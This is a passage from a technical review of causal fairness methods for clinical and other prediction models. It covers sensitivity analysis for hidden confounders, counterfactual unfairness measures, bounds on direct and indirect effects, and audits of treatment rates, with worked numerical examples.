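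These failures occurred in data designed to have a known answer. Analysts at a real hospital do not know which features are misleading, and they have no matched copy of its patients without the disparity. Roy and colleagues therefore want analysts to choose and justify the features before an audit and report them with the result. They also say their tool does not establish causal effects.

Plečko applied the decomposition into direct, indirect and spurious effects to survival after admission to intensive care, using Australian admissions from January 2023 to July 2024. The overall survival difference between Indigenous and other patients was not statistically distinguishable from zero after 80 days, but the individual effects were substantial. The indirect effect, which runs through worse chronic health and more severe illness, reduced Indigenous patients' survival by almost three percentage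 points at 50 days and continued to grow until 180 days. The direct and spurious effects favoured Indigenous patients.

Plečko names two hidden confounders that could distort these results. Genetic variation might affect both Indigenous status and susceptibility to disease. Remoteness might be related to Indigenous status, how ill patients are on arrival and how well they do after leaving hospital, so it could bias all three effects. Plečko leaves a sensitivity analysis for such confounders to future work. Remoteness might be measurable, however, because the registry already uses postcodes to estimate socioeconomic status, and these could also show roughly how far patients live from a hospital.

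The study does include a sensitivity analysis for another problem. Patients who die can no longer return to intensive care, and the same unrecorded factors may cause both death and readmission. Plečko varied the strength of this relationship and recalculated the differences in readmission. The paper lists unmeasured frailty as one of these factors. If frailty also makes patients more severely ill on admission, it is a hidden shared cause of a mediator and survival, as in the example of the neutral doctor. The readmission analysis does not cover the resulting bias in the direct and indirect effects.

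### How often studies report the assumption

There seems to be no published count of how often clinical fairness studies state that they assume no hidden confounders, or test what would happen if that assumption failed. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) screened 820 records and found 63 fairness metrics in 42 articles, but they excluded causal measures that require counterfactual predictions, so their review does not provide this count. They cite another review that found only six uses of individual fairness metrics in health care, so there may have been few studies to count.

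Reporting guidelines have probably not filled the gap. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for clinical prediction models, asks developers to address fairness, but Matos and colleagues call its treatment of the subject cautious and unspecific. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* adds that adherence to such guidelines has historically been very poor.

Externally controlled trials, which compare treated patients with patients from outside the trial, are a rough comparison for fairness studies because both depend on there being no hidden differences between the groups. *Design, Conduct, and Analysis of Externally Controlled Trials* reports that 17.8% of these trials included a sensitivity analysis of the main outcome. Only two trials (1.1%) calculated how much bias could affect the result, and both considered an unrecorded confounder. Fairness studies may run such checks more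 or less often.

One exception, *A study on group fairness in healthcare outcomes for nursing home residents* (2023), estimates the effect of living in a nursing home on health outcomes in the Basque Country during the Covid-19 pandemic. It checks whether different estimation methods agree and assesses how strongly an unobserved factor would have to affect both nursing-home residence and the outcome to overturn the conclusion. Agreement alone would not be enough, because a confounder missing from the data could bias all the methods in the same way.

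In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) propose that fairness studies include a "Causal Card" listing the causal diagram, its important assumptions and omissions, and whether the findings change under other plausible diagrams. To show why this is needed, they ran three algorithms for inferring causal diagrams on the Adult income dataset. The resulting diagrams differed in which fairness-relevant pathways they contained, and some pathways were left unresolved. They worry that such qualifications disappear when a result leaves the research team. For instance, "we identified no causal pathway in this diagram" may become "ethnicity does not affect the outcome".

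A Causal Card for the Stanford model would have to state that the hidden causes of illness have the same distribution in every ethnic group. Clinicians who know the patients could challenge that claim, which they would have no reason to suspect from the AUC and the fairness penalty.

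## Measuring how far a counterfactually fair predictor can fail

Researchers cannot use health records to prove or disprove the assumption that the hidden causes of illness are distributed the same way in every ethnic group. In a sensitivity analysis, they instead ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion.

### The logic of sensitivity analysis

Kilbertus and colleagues trace the method back to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. In simplified form it has four steps:

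1. Choose a strength for the hidden confounder's influence.
2. Treat that strength as known and estimate the effect.
3. Repeat with greater strengths until the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.
4. Ask an expert whether a confounder that strong is plausible. If it isn't, accept the effect as real.

Once an analyst fixes the strength of the unobserved confounding, everything else becomes identifiable. In the need score example from the start, an analyst who sets the covariance term to −1.5 gets an effect of −0.5. The analyst chooses the covariance, whereas someone fitting an autoencoder tries to learn the hidden variable from the records.

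A common sensitivity parameter is the correlation between two noise variables. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) uses it for effects that run through a mediator, and proves that in a linear model every correlation between −1 and 1 fits the data equally well. The correlation between the two sets of residuals can't show that the noise correlation is small, because least squares makes those residuals uncorrelated however strong the confounding is. *Adaptive Bootstrap Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses in the Mediation Pathway Analysis* (2023) nevertheless uses it this way. The paper finds that an effect in the ELEMENT health dataset would vanish at a noise correlation of 0.16, and concludes that the bias could be negligible because the residual correlation was practically zero.

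Few experts have an opinion about the size of a noise correlation, so the 2010 paper also converts it into shares of variance. The squared correlation equals the share of the mediator's unexplained variance that the confounder accounts for, multiplied by the same share for the outcome. The Dutch effect through SES would vanish at a correlation of 0.1, which childhood poverty might well be strong enough to produce. In a linear model, a hidden cause produces that correlation if it accounts for 10% of the unexplained variance in both SES and admission, or 40% in one and 2.5% in the other.

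### From a fair predictor to a measure of unfairness

Kilbertus and colleagues adapted this logic to counterfactual fairness. They compare Model A, which the analyst believes, with Model B, which has the same arrows but correlated noise. In their law school example, race (A) affects earlier grades (G) and the admission test score (L), and grades also affect the test score:

G = f_G(A) + ε_G
L = f_L(A, G) + ε_L

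The functions are polynomials and the noise is normally distributed. In Model A the two noise terms are independent, and in Model B they have correlation p. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fit Model A, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.
2. Compute each student's residuals and train a predictor of first-year grades on the residuals alone. If Model A is right, this predictor is counterfactually fair.
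3. Choose a value of p and fit Model B to the same data.
4. Compute each student's noise values in Model B, change the student's race, and recompute grades and then the test score. The result stands in for the true counterfactual student.
5. Compute the counterfactual student's residuals with Model A's equations, and feed them to the predictor.
6. Square the difference between the student's two predictions, and average over all n students.

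Kilbertus and colleagues call the result counterfactual unfairness:

CFU = (1/n) Σ (Ŷᵢ − Ŷᵢ′)²

Ŷᵢ is the prediction for the real student and Ŷᵢ′ is the prediction for the counterfactual one. A CFU of 0.04 means changing race typically moves a prediction by about 0.2. If Model A is right, the CFU is zero.

An analyst can plot the CFU against p, or choose an unacceptable CFU and find the smallest correlation that produces it. Experts should decide what counts as unacceptable, though Kilbertus and colleagues suggest one possible limit, the unfairness of a predictor that ignores the causal diagram.

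### Searching over many correlations

Two features have only one correlation to vary. With more features, the analyst caps the absolute size of every correlation at p_max and searches for the combination with the highest CFU within that limit. The analyst can also fix some correlations at zero if there is reason to think those features share no hidden cause. Trying ten values for each correlation would take 1,000 fits for three features and a million for four.

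Setting every permitted correlation to the cap may produce an impossible correlation matrix, so it is not a reliable shortcut. Suppose one feature's noise has the same correlation with the noise of every other feature, and the others' noise is mutually uncorrelated. Kilbertus and colleagues show that with m features, this correlation cannot exceed 1/√(m − 1). The limit is 0.71 for three features and 0.18 for the 33 mediators in the Dutch data.

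Kilbertus and colleagues use gradient ascent instead. The algorithm starts from small random correlations, refits Model B, computes the CFU, and adjusts the correlations in the direction that increases it. A squashing function keeps each correlation under the cap. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee a valid correlation matrix. For example, three noise variables cannot all have correlations of −0.6 with one another, but the search does not rule out values close to that. The search can also stop at a local maximum below the true worst case.

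### Law students and NHS staff

Kilbertus and colleagues plotted the CFU on the law school data for negative and positive correlations. It rose noticeably as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, climbed only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose more steeply again. Negative correlations gave lower values than positive ones, which they consider specific to this dataset.

The other experiment used the 2014 staff survey of the UK's National Health Service. This is the closer of the two to health data, although it covers employees, not patients. Kilbertus and colleagues averaged related answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, into indices of satisfaction with the organisation, the manager and the job, and predicted overall health from them. Race was the protected attribute. In their diagram, race affects all three indices, satisfaction with the organisation affects the other two,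 and satisfaction with the manager affects satisfaction with the job. All three noise terms may be correlated. Much as before, the worst-case CFU rose early, levelled off and rose slightly again near the end.

They suspected that a slight misspecification of the model caused the first jump by adding an error to the generated counterfactuals that matters only while the correlation is small. They attributed the last rise to numerical instability, since the covariance matrix becomes almost unusable as the correlation approaches 1. Kilbertus (2021) describes both experiments again in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, but omits the first explanation and adds that the CFU should be zero at zero correlation, apart from numerical error.

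### Why the curves should be flat

In fact, the CFU should be zero at every correlation in both experiments. Take an invented student from a disadvantaged group (A = 1), with standardised grades of 0.5 and a test score of 0.5. Model A and a Model B with a correlation of 0.5 both fit the data perfectly:

- Both models: G = −0.5A + ε_G
- Model A: L = −0.3A + 0.6G + ε_L
- Model B: L = −0.5A + 0.2G + ε_L

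(In Model B, the noise has standard deviation 1 for grades and 0.8 for the test.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in grades | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Noise in test score | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Grades had A been 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Test score had A been 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The models differ in how much grades affect the test, but they produce the same counterfactual student. That student's residuals under Model A are again 1.0 and 0.5, so the prediction does not change.

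For every student, Model A's residual for grades is ε_G, and its residual for the test is Model B's ε_L minus the part that ε_G predicts, here 0.4ε_G. Race affects neither noise term, so it cannot affect the residuals or any prediction based on them. The same argument applies to the NHS diagram, where race has an arrow to all three indices. The residuals can depend on race, as Kilbertus and colleagues warn, if the diagram lacks an arrow from race to a later feature or if race itself is confounded, but neither is true of the two models they tested.

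The positive values therefore probably come from the penalty on large weights and from numerical error. The shape of the published curves fits this reading. They jump and then level off, whereas the CFU would start flat and grow 81-fold between correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 if confounding moved predictions in proportion to the correlation. The final rise also fits, because the invented Model B would need an effect of grades of −0.8 at a correlation of 0.9 and −4.3 at 0.99 to match the same data. The penalty pulls such weights towards zero, so Model B no longer reproduces the difference between the groups.

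Correlated noise does matter when separating direct from indirect effects, as in the neutral doctor example. The total effect of race on the test score is −0.6 in both models, but the direct effect is −0.3 in Model A and −0.5 in Model B. Suppose a law school considers the path through grades fair and the direct path unfair. If it used Model A when Model B was true, it would add 0.3 to this student's test score instead of 0.5. Kilbertus and colleagues describe how to extend their procedure to chosen paths. The extension could detect this error, but they did not test it.

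### The comparison with ordinary predictors

Kilbertus and colleagues also trained two ordinary predictors, one on all the variables and one on everything except race. Both were less fair than the counterfactually fair predictor at every correlation in both experiments, and the researchers concluded that the counterfactually fair predictor remains fairer even under strong confounding.

However, Kilbertus and colleagues measured the unfairness of the ordinary predictors with a different formula. They averaged, over the real students, the squared difference between the ordinary prediction and the fair predictor's prediction. This calculation uses no counterfactual students. A predictor that gave everybody the same number would be fair under any causal model, but its unfairness score would be at least as large as the variance of the fair predictions. The fair predictor would score zero, however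 badly confounded it was. Kilbertus and colleagues explain that what matters in practice is how far predictions are from ones that satisfy the fairness criterion. This justification works only if the fair predictor is fair, which is what they are testing.

A proper comparison would run all three predictors on the same counterfactual students. The fair predictor would probably still have the lowest CFU if only the features were confounded. In the invented example, the prediction from a predictor that averages grades and test score would change by 0.55 for every student, giving a CFU of 0.30, compared with zero for the fair predictor.

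A predictor built to be counterfactually fair can be less fair than the raw feature if the protected attribute is confounded. In the earlier example, where deprivation is a confounder, changing ethnicity moves the supposedly fair residual score by 0.8 and the raw feature X by only 0.5. Their CFUs are 0.64 and 0.25 respectively, so the hospital would have been fairer if it had used X unadjusted.

### Confounding of ethnicity itself

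The procedure limits how strongly the features' noise terms can correlate with each other, but it leaves out any correlation between those terms and the protected attribute. For ethnicity, the omitted correlation is the greater concern. For instance, a nurse's country of birth may influence both their recorded race and what they expect from an employer, and correlations among the three satisfaction indices don't represent that shared influence.

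The same measure can show what such a confounder would do. Suppose X has variance 1 within each group, 20% of patients belong to the minority, and the analyst scores patients on the residual after subtracting the whole group difference. If ethnicity and the noise in X have correlation p, then changing a patient's ethnicity moves the score by

p / (s√(1 − p²)),

where s is the standard deviation of A, here √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4.

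| Correlation between ethnicity and noise | Change in every score | CFU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 2.08 |

A correlation of 0.3 moves every patient's score by more than three-quarters of a standard deviation. The change also depends on the size of the minority. If the minority made up 5% of patients, a correlation of 0.1 would move scores by 0.46 standard deviations instead of 0.25. An expert would do better to judge the change in scores directly, by considering how different the groups would be if ethnicity had no effect on X.

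Additive noise is another restriction. Kilbertus and colleagues say that their framework could handle other functions and non-normal noise, but they use neither in their experiments. Most of the Stanford features were yes-or-no entries, and adding a patient's noise to a new group average could produce impossible values, such as 0.7 for a diabetes diagnosis. In the staff survey, it could produce a satisfaction score above 5.

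Varying p also does not test the assumption that each person keeps the same noise in the other group. In Silva's counterexample, a person's potential values in the two groups have a correlation of 0.5, so the CFU is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, whereas a model with additive noise would give a CFU of zero.

### What later work has relaxed

Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, object that a single number cannot capture how confounding may vary between treatment groups, mediator values and kinds of patient. They replace the noise correlation with two quantities that can vary in these ways. The first, v, measures how much the average outcome varies with the hidden confounder. The second, γ, limits how many times more common any value of the confounder can become among people with a particular mediator value. The resulting distortion at that mediator value is at most √(v(γ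 − 1)), so v = 0.04 and γ = 1.25 allow a distortion of up to 0.1. The method requires no model of the noise, but the treatment must be randomised. For ethnicity, which is not randomised, an analyst would need further sensitivity parameters. Ohnishi and Li mention this extension but do not develop it.

Some recent audits apply the idea more loosely. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, measure how often a credit decision changes when the applicant's sex changes along forbidden paths only. They add a binary hidden confounder at four strengths from 0 to 1.5, refitting the model and recalculating the rate each time. Among 10,000 synthetic applicants with built-in discrimination, the rate was 43%, and the lower end of its confidence interval stayed at about 21% or more, well above their 5% compliance limit. They do not specify which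 variables the confounder affects or why 1.5 should be the maximum, so an expert would have little basis for judging whether the range is plausible. Omitting the direct arrow from sex to the outcome in the causal diagram changed the result far more, as the rate fell to 1.2% and the audit missed the discrimination.

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm to infer causal diagrams from 100 resampled versions of the data, repeat the fairness audit with each diagram, and report the spread of the results. In a synthetic test with three variables, the algorithm produced 327 diagrams without background knowledge and 109 when they specified that nothing could cause the protected attribute. With that constraint, the average variance of a person's counterfactual score under a logistic regression fell from 0.0126 to 0.0006. But the algorithm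 assumes that no two variables share a hidden cause, so the results can be wrong even when their spread is narrow.

*The Fragility of Fairness* applies sensitivity analysis to measures that compare groups, such as demographic parity, using three types of classifier and 14 standard datasets. It reports that even minor biases in a dataset can overturn a fairness assessment. For selection bias, the sensitivity parameter is the share of the population missing from the data. A hospital could estimate that share from census figures more easily than it could guess a noise correlation.

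Schröder et al. and Rho et al. drop the additive-noise model and allow hidden confounders of the protected attribute. Both calculate ranges of possible values.

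## Bounds on direct and indirect effects when confounders are hidden

Suppose a hospital has 100 majority and 100 minority patients, and sends a nurse to 50 of the majority and 30 of the minority. Because ethnicity and the need for a visit may share hidden causes, the records cannot show how many of the minority patients would have got a visit had they belonged to the majority, but the number must lie between 0 and 100. Belonging to the minority therefore changed their visit rate by between −70 percentage points (30 − 100) and +30 points (30 − 0).

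Finding such a range is called partial identification. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, call bounds valid if no value outside them is possible given the true distribution of the data, and sharp if the data could have come from a process whose effect lies at either end. The range of −70 to +30 is valid and sharp but not much use, because a range calculated this way is always 100 points wide and includes zero, however many patients the hospital has. To narrow it, an analyst has to assume something about where the hidden causes lie or how strong they are.

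### Assuming where the hidden cause lies

In the earlier example of the neutral doctor, hidden frailty affected both severity of illness and the doctor's decision, but nothing confounded ethnicity. Records can sometimes prove direct discrimination under that assumption. Suppose 80 patients in each group are severely ill, and a nurse visits 48 of these in the majority and 24 in the minority. If all 200 patients had been severely ill:

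- The majority would have had between 48 and 68 visits, depending on what happened to the 20 patients who are in fact mildly ill.
- The minority would have had between 24 and 44 visits, for the same reason.

The minority's visit rate would therefore have been between 44 points lower (24 − 68) and 4 points lower (44 − 48). Frailty cannot entirely explain this difference, however strong its influence. But if only 50 patients in each group were severely ill, with 30 and 15 visits, the range would be −65 to +35 points, even with the same visit rates among severe cases.

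In general, if M is severity and Y = 1 means a visit, the effect of ethnicity with everyone's severity set to m lies between

P(Y = 1, M = m | A = 1) + P(Y = 0, M = m | A = 0) − 1

and

1 − P(Y = 0, M = m | A = 1) − P(Y = 1, M = m | A = 0).

Breum and colleagues also discuss bounds for a version of the direct effect that, unlike the one defined earlier, fixes severity at one value for everyone. According to Ohnishi and Li, bounds that place no limit on the strength of confounding are likely to be too wide to be informative.

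Bhadane and colleagues tested the six largest Berkeley departments in this way. The statistician William Kruskal had objected to the original analysis because a hidden factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. When Bhadane and colleagues allowed for such a factor, the data fit a model in which sex has no direct effect, so they concluded that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable".

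The test was unlikely to give any other result. A department's range can exclude zero only if the percentage of men who applied there plus the percentage of women who applied there exceeds 100. These percentages total 200 across all six departments, so at most one department could have met the condition, regardless of admission decisions. Health records with dozens of diagnoses would have the same problem.

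### Limiting the strength of the hidden cause

Schröder and colleagues instead limit how strongly a hidden factor may be related to the protected attribute. They use a general form of the marginal sensitivity model. For two groups, its condition is

1/Γ ≤ odds(A = 1 | z) / odds(A = 1 | z, u) ≤ Γ,

where z stands for the recorded confounders, u for the hidden factor, and Γ (gamma) for the sensitivity parameter. The odds are the probability of belonging to the minority divided by the probability of not belonging to it. If Γ = 1, the hidden factor carries no information about ethnicity beyond the recorded confounders, so it cannot confound anything. If Γ = 2, knowing the factor can at most double or halve the odds. Equivalently, no value of the factor is more than twice as common in one group as in the other.

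In the nurse example, suppose a hidden factor completely determines which majority patients get a visit, so 50% of majority patients have the factor. If Γ = 2, between 25% and 75% of minority patients could have it. Their visit rate if they had been in the majority could therefore also be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

| Γ | Minority patients' visit rate had they been in the majority | Effect of belonging to the minority (points) |
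|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −20 |
| 1.2 | 42% to 58% | −28 to −12 |
| 1.5 | 33% to 67% | −37 to −3 |
| 2 | 25% to 75% | −45 to +5 |
| 5 | 10% to 90% | −60 to +20 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | −70 to +30 |

The range first includes zero at Γ = 1.67. An analyst who thinks a hidden confounder could be that strong cannot rule out that ethnicity had no effect.

Setting Γ = 1 determines the average effect but not how many individuals lost a visit. Of the 100 minority patients, 30 got a visit and 50 would have got one had they belonged to the majority. Between 20 and 50 therefore lost a visit because of their ethnicity, and up to 30 others gained one. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on the share of people harmed along direct and indirect pathways. In one of its examples, the direct path harms half the population and the indirect path harms the other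 half, yet nobody is worse off overall because each person's harm and benefit cancel out. These bounds assume no hidden confounding, so a study that reports bounds has not necessarily allowed for it.

### From nested counterfactuals to single interventions

Sensitivity models like this one limit the result of a single intervention, such as changing everyone's ethnicity. The direct effect involves a nested counterfactual, which combines two interventions. Schröder and colleagues bridge the gap in four steps:

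1. Write the average outcome for the whole population as a weighted average of the two groups, and solve for the group of interest.
2. Split the population average into single interventions: the effect of ethnicity and severity on the outcome, and the effect of ethnicity on severity.
3. Replace each of these with its highest or lowest possible value, given one Γ for the outcome and another for the mediator.
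4. Combine the results with the parts that the data supply.

For majority patients, the bounds on the direct effect are

DE± = (1/P(A = 0)) Σ P±(y | m, z, A = 1) P±(m | z, A = 0) P(z) − (P(A = 1)/P(A = 0)) Σ P(y | m, z, A = 1) P(m | z, A = 0) P(z) − P(y | A = 0),

where P⁺ and P⁻ are the limits from step 3.

This published formula is wrong when the groups differ in the recorded confounders. The second sum is meant to remove the minority patients' contribution, so it should use their distribution, P(z | A = 1), instead of P(z). Suppose the two groups are equally large, nurses visit 60% of old patients and 20% of young ones regardless of ethnicity, and 75% of the majority but 25% of the minority are old. The direct effect is zero, but at Γ = 1 the formula gives −10 percentage points. Ethnic groups often differ in age, as in the Dutch and Australian studies, so anyone using the method on health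 records would need to correct this. The second sum also relies on knowing the severity that minority patients would have had in the majority, which is unknown if ethnicity and severity share a hidden cause.

Step 2 assumes that no hidden factor affects both the mediator and the outcome, and Schröder and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Plečko and Bareinboim list five harmful kinds of hidden cause, and the method handles only those that ethnicity shares with the outcome or with a mediator. It therefore does not handle childhood poverty, whether the diagram treats socioeconomic status (SES) as a mediator or as a recorded confounder.

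### Training a predictor for the worst case

Schröder and colleagues also use the bounds to train a neural network that minimises prediction error while keeping the direct, indirect and spurious effects below a threshold, even at the worst end of their ranges. They compared this "robust" model with a standard model and a "naive" fair model that assumes no hidden confounding. None of their experiments uses health data. The table gives results for one set of 20,000 simulated people, in which a hidden cause affects both the attribute and the outcome at "confounding level 2". The threshold for both fair models was 0.02.

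| | Standard | Naive | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0.06 to 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Indirect effect | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.04 to −0.02 | −0.02 to −0.01 |
| Spurious effect | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AUC | 0.825 | 0.789 | 0.762 |

The robust model has the smallest effects, but hidden confounding may not be the reason. Any valid range includes the value for Γ = 1, so even without hidden confounding, the naive model's direct effect was at least 0.05, above its target of 0.02. Its results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.05 over five training runs.

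An analyst can measure a predictor's direct effect exactly by changing only the recorded ethnicity. Hidden confounders cannot bias this test, so the direct effect does not need bounds. Only the indirect and spurious effects depend on how the rest of the record would have changed.

The simulated data also contain very little hidden confounding. Schröder and colleagues varied the "confounding level" from 1 to 4, but this level is the hidden variable's average, and a hidden variable confounds only to the extent that it differs between people. Its variance was about 0.018 at every level. Among people with the same recorded confounder, the hidden variable makes the two groups' chances of the outcome differ by less than half a percentage point. The experiment shows that the training method can reduce the measured effects, but it hardly tests protection against a strong hidden confounder.

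That reduction can come with a large loss of accuracy. At level 3, the robust model's AUC was 0.523, barely better than chance, compared with 0.804 for the standard model. The robust model lost the least accuracy at level 2.

In the real-data example, the models predict prison sentences for drug offenders in a US survey of inmates, with race as the protected attribute and previous convictions as the mediator. Schröder and colleagues treated family members' imprisonment and citizenship as unobserved and set Γ = 2. The standard model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, whereas the robust model predicted similar lengths. Nobody knows the true effects in these data, so the example cannot show whether the bounds contain them. Raising Γ from 1 to 4 increased the prediction error only slightly, so in this case protecting against hidden confounding added little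 error beyond that from enforcing fairness.

### Choosing Γ for ethnicity

Schröder and colleagues suggest setting Γ by comparison with a recorded variable, for example by assuming that the hidden factor is no stronger than that variable, or at most some multiple of it. For ethnicity, an analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Estimate each patient's odds of belonging to the minority from age and sex.
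2. Add a recorded variable, such as whether the patient needs an interpreter, and estimate the odds again.
3. Divide the larger of the two odds by the smaller for each patient. The highest ratio is the Γ for a hidden factor as strong as that variable.

Suppose the minority makes up 20% of patients of a given age and sex, but 60% of those who need an interpreter. The odds of belonging to the minority rise from 0.25 to 1.5, so Γ = 6, far above the 1.67 at which the nurse example becomes inconclusive. If the comparison were smoking, and the minority made up 22% of smokers, Γ would be only 1.13 and the effect would remain clearly negative. The conclusion can therefore depend on which variable is used for comparison.

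The most plausible hidden causes of ethnicity require an even larger Γ. If 95% of patients whose parents were born in a certain country belong to the minority, their odds of belonging to it are 19 and Γ is 76. If parents' country of birth matched recorded ethnicity exactly, as in the earlier deprivation example, no finite Γ would be enough. Γ also doesn't limit how strongly the hidden factor affects the outcome, so the bounds have to cover the worst case. A factor that nearly determines ethnicity but hardly affects health therefore needs the same Γ as one that severely harms health.

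A limit on both relationships would help. Ohnishi and Li use one for hidden causes of a mediator and the outcome, and calibrate it by asking how much of the outcome's unexplained variation the hidden factor could account for. Suppose the mediator is severity and the outcome is a nurse's visit that half of patients get, so the outcome's variance is 0.25. A hidden factor that accounts for 4% of this variance contributes 0.01. If no value of the factor becomes more than twice as common among patients with a given severity, the factor can distort the average outcome at that severity by at most 10 percentage points. A clinician could probably judge a percentage of the unexplained variation more easily than a value of Γ. However, the method assumes that the attribute is randomised.

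### Sampling without a strength parameter

Rho and colleagues do not use Γ. Their method needs only categorical data and works as follows:

1. An algorithm that allows for hidden causes finds the causal diagrams that fit the data, and the analyst removes implausible ones.
2. The method replaces each hidden cause with a variable that has a finite number of categories. Rho and colleagues prove that this loses nothing if there are enough categories. For four connected yes-or-no variables, 17 are enough (2⁴ + 1).
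3. The computer repeatedly draws random equations and hidden distributions that fit the records.
4. It calculates the effects for each draw and reports the range that contains the middle 95%.

This method can include a hidden cause of the mediator and the outcome, unlike Schröder and colleagues' bounds. In a simulation with 50,000 observations, its ranges contained the true effects.

Rho and colleagues then studied who received a high risk score from COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. The table gives their ranges in percentage points, with widths in brackets. The direct effect of age is for a change from over 30 to under 30, and the other age figures are for the opposite change.

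| Attribute | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (African-American or other) | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 (4.2) | 25.4 |
| Age (over or under 30) | 3.3 to 45.1 (41.8) | −11.1 to −3.5 (7.6) | −26.1 to 31.6 (57.7) | −20.2 |
| Sex (male or female) | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 (18.5) | −12.8 to 15.2 (28.0) | 6.3 |

The result for race is precise because of the causal diagram, which contains no path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by assumption, and the whole gap of 25.4 points has to be spurious. The width of 4.2 reflects uncertainty from sampling, not from hidden confounding. By contrast, Nabi and Shpitser's diagram lets race affect previous convictions. The results for age are more typical of this approach. Being under 30 directly raises the chance of a high score by between 3 and 45 points.

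A Bayesian method without Γ still makes assumptions about hidden causes. It starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a plausibility to each possibility before anyone looks at the data. Where the data cannot distinguish between possibilities, the prior still affects the answer, however many records there are. In the nurse example, the unknown visit rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, but a prior that favoured middling rates would give a narrower 95% range. Rho and colleagues suggest approximating the worst case with the lowest and highest values drawn.

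Large health datasets would also be difficult to handle. If the 35 variables in the Dutch study were all yes-or-no and hidden causes connected them, each hidden cause would need about 34 billion categories, so an analyst would first have to combine most of the diagnoses.

### Uncertainty about the causal diagram

Valério and colleagues repeat a fairness audit with many causal diagrams but do not allow for hidden shared causes. Their results for COMPAS data show how much this matters. They trained their own models to predict reoffending and specified that nothing could cause race, age or sex. Across 352 diagrams, when race was changed from white to African-American, one model switched 28.8% of the white defendants it had rated low-risk to high-risk, with a 95% interval of 28.8% to 28.8%.

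Rho and colleagues' diagram implies that changing race would have no effect on the COMPAS score. The two studies examine different predictors, but their diagrams also differ in how they account for the association between race and previous convictions. If there are no hidden causes and nothing can cause race, the association must be an effect of race, whereas Rho and colleagues attribute it to a hidden shared cause. So even if the interval is narrow across hundreds of diagrams, a diagram excluded from the algorithm's search could give a completely different answer.

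*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) relies on the Standard Fairness Model, and so assumes that none of the five harmful kinds of hidden cause is present.

### Narrow bounds or wide bounds

A range of −28 to −12 points is easier to act on than one of −70 to +30, but it is only as credible as the choice of Γ = 1.2. The wide range is hard to dispute but rarely supports a conclusion. Analysts don't have to choose between them, because the narrow range widens into the other as Γ increases. It is most useful to report the Γ at which the conclusion changes, alongside the Γ of some familiar recorded variables, so that readers who disagree about the likely strength of hidden confounding can judge for themselves.

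For direct and indirect effects, this report would still omit hidden causes of the mediator and the outcome. Such a cause made the Dutch finding about SES fragile. Bounds without a strength parameter are worth calculating here because they can be conclusive when most patients have the same value of the mediator, as when 80 out of 100 were severely ill.

Wide bounds are a poor basis for training a predictor. If hidden causes of ethnicity and severity could be arbitrarily strong, changing a patient's ethnicity could change their severity by any amount. Any model that gave much weight to severity would then have a large indirect effect in the worst case. To guarantee a small indirect effect, the hospital would have to nearly ignore how ill patients are when allocating nurses.

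## Auditing treatment and error rates without counterfactual ethnicity

An auditor can ask whether equally needy patients get equal treatment, or whether a model makes mistakes equally often in every ethnic group. Neither question requires imagining the same patient with a different ethnicity. The treatment question still involves a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to a patient without the drug. But doctors often withhold drugs, so this is much easier to make sense of than a change of ethnicity. Hidden confounding remains a problem because doctors act on facts that are missing from the record.

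### How equal treatment rates can hide unequal care

Suppose a hospital has a new drug for a deadly infection, and 100 majority and 100 minority patients whose records look alike. In each group, 20 patients would die without the drug, and doctors give it to 30. The majority patients' doctors notice who is struggling to breathe, which nobody records, and treat 15 of the 20. The minority patients' doctors can't choose this well because they share no language with their patients. They choose more or less at random and treat 6 of the 20. The recorded treatment rate is 30% in both groups, but the drug reached 75% of the majority patients who needed it and only 30% of the minority patients who did.

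If the drug always works, 5 majority and 14 minority patients die, all untreated. The minority's doctors may have missed more patients who needed the drug, or the minority may have had more such patients to begin with. These deaths alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, because nobody knows how many of the treated patients would have died without the drug.

Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, call the quantity of interest the "treatment rate among the needy":

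P(T = 1 | Y(0) = 1, A = a)

T = 1 means that the patient got the treatment, and Y(0) = 1 means that the patient would have had the bad outcome without it. Without hidden confounding between treatment and outcome, patients who need the drug would be as likely to get it as anyone else in their group with the same record. The auditor could then use the ordinary treatment rate, which gives the misleading 30% for both groups.

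### Patients from before the drug existed

Byun and colleagues use records from before the treatment became available. Nobody could get it then, so every outcome is an untreated one, and doctors' choices did not determine whose untreated outcome the auditor sees. The death rate among patients with a given record is therefore an unbiased estimate of their risk without treatment, even if the record omits breathlessness. Two assumptions connect this earlier period to the later one:

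- Patients with the same record have the same risk without treatment in both periods.
- In each group, the patients who would die without treatment have the same mix of recorded characteristics in both periods.

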